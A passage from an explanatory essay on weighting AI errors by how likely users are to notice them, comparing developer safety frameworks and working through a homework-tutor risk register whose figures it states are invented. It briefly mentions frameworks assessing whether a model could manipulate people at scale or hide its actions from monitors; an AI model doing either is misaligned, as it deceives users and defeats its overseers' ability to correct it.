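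Some of the criteria AI developers use resemble parts of the residual-harm formula. OpenAI considers whether a harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which concerns recovery. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and people who notice manipulation are better able to resist it. The framework also covers whether a model could hide what it is doing from those who monitor it, although in that case the developer is the audience that has to notice.

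The frameworks do consider how much users know, but in their case a user's failure to notice a mistake can prevent harm. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends partly on whether a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. A novice who couldn't spot a mistake in the model's instructions would be more likely to fail, and everyone else would be safer. An audience-aware weight would penalize that mistake heavily. Developers should therefore apply the weight only to questions they want the model to answer well.

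These companies also test for ordinary errors and publish results on medical questions and made-up facts. But their commitments to hold back a dangerous model are in the frameworks, and none of these three made a release depend on how often users notice wrong answers. A company could add such a condition without changing how it handles weapons, for example by limiting the residual harm to children from advice about medicines.

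### A risk-register entry for a homework tutor

Organisations often record risks in a *risk register*, a table that lists what could go wrong, how they will respond and who is responsible. The entry below is for a mathematics tutor that sometimes gives a convincing explanation of a wrong method, such as adding fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms. Its figures are invented.

| | Pupils aged 11 working alone | Teachers preparing worksheets |
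|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 explanations | 40 | 20 |
| Would use the explanation if it looked right | 90% | 90% |
| Notice the error | 15% | 90% |
| Correct it after noticing | 60% | 95% |
| Errors that get through | 32.8 | 2.6 |
| Pupils misled by each one | 1 | 25 |
| Study time lost per pupil | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| **Total study time lost** | **66 hours** | **131 hours** |
| Right explanations rejected | 8% | 3% |
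| Limit on study time lost | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Response | Check every worked example with a calculator program | The same, and check the answer key |
| Person responsible | Head of mathematics content | Head of mathematics content |
| Next review | When the model changes | When the model changes |

Pupils see more errors because they ask vaguer questions, as they did in Abdelghani's experiment, and they also miss far more of them. Yet errors shown to teachers waste twice as much study time in total, because each one a teacher misses reaches a class of 25. If errors were weighted only by whether people catch them, one shown to a pupil would count about six times as much as one shown to a teacher. But when class size is included, an error shown to a teacher wastes about four times as much study time as one shown to a pupil.

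The table includes a row for rejected explanations so that the developer can't solve the problem just by adding a warning. If a pupil loses five minutes by rejecting a right explanation, the 8% already loses pupils about 66 hours, as much as the errors do. A warning that doubled that share would waste more time than it could save, even if pupils then caught every error.

Checking the examples with a calculator program is a better response, because it removes errors before anyone sees them. If it removed 80% of the errors for both audiences, the pupils would lose about 13 hours and the teachers' classes about 26, and both totals would be within the limit. But the remaining errors would be ones a calculator can't find, and people may also find them harder to notice. If the teachers then noticed only 80% of them, their classes would lose 43 hours. A similar drop would hardly affect the pupils'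 total, because they caught so few errors already. The head of mathematics content should therefore keep the teachers' entry open until a new group of teachers has tried the corrected tutor.
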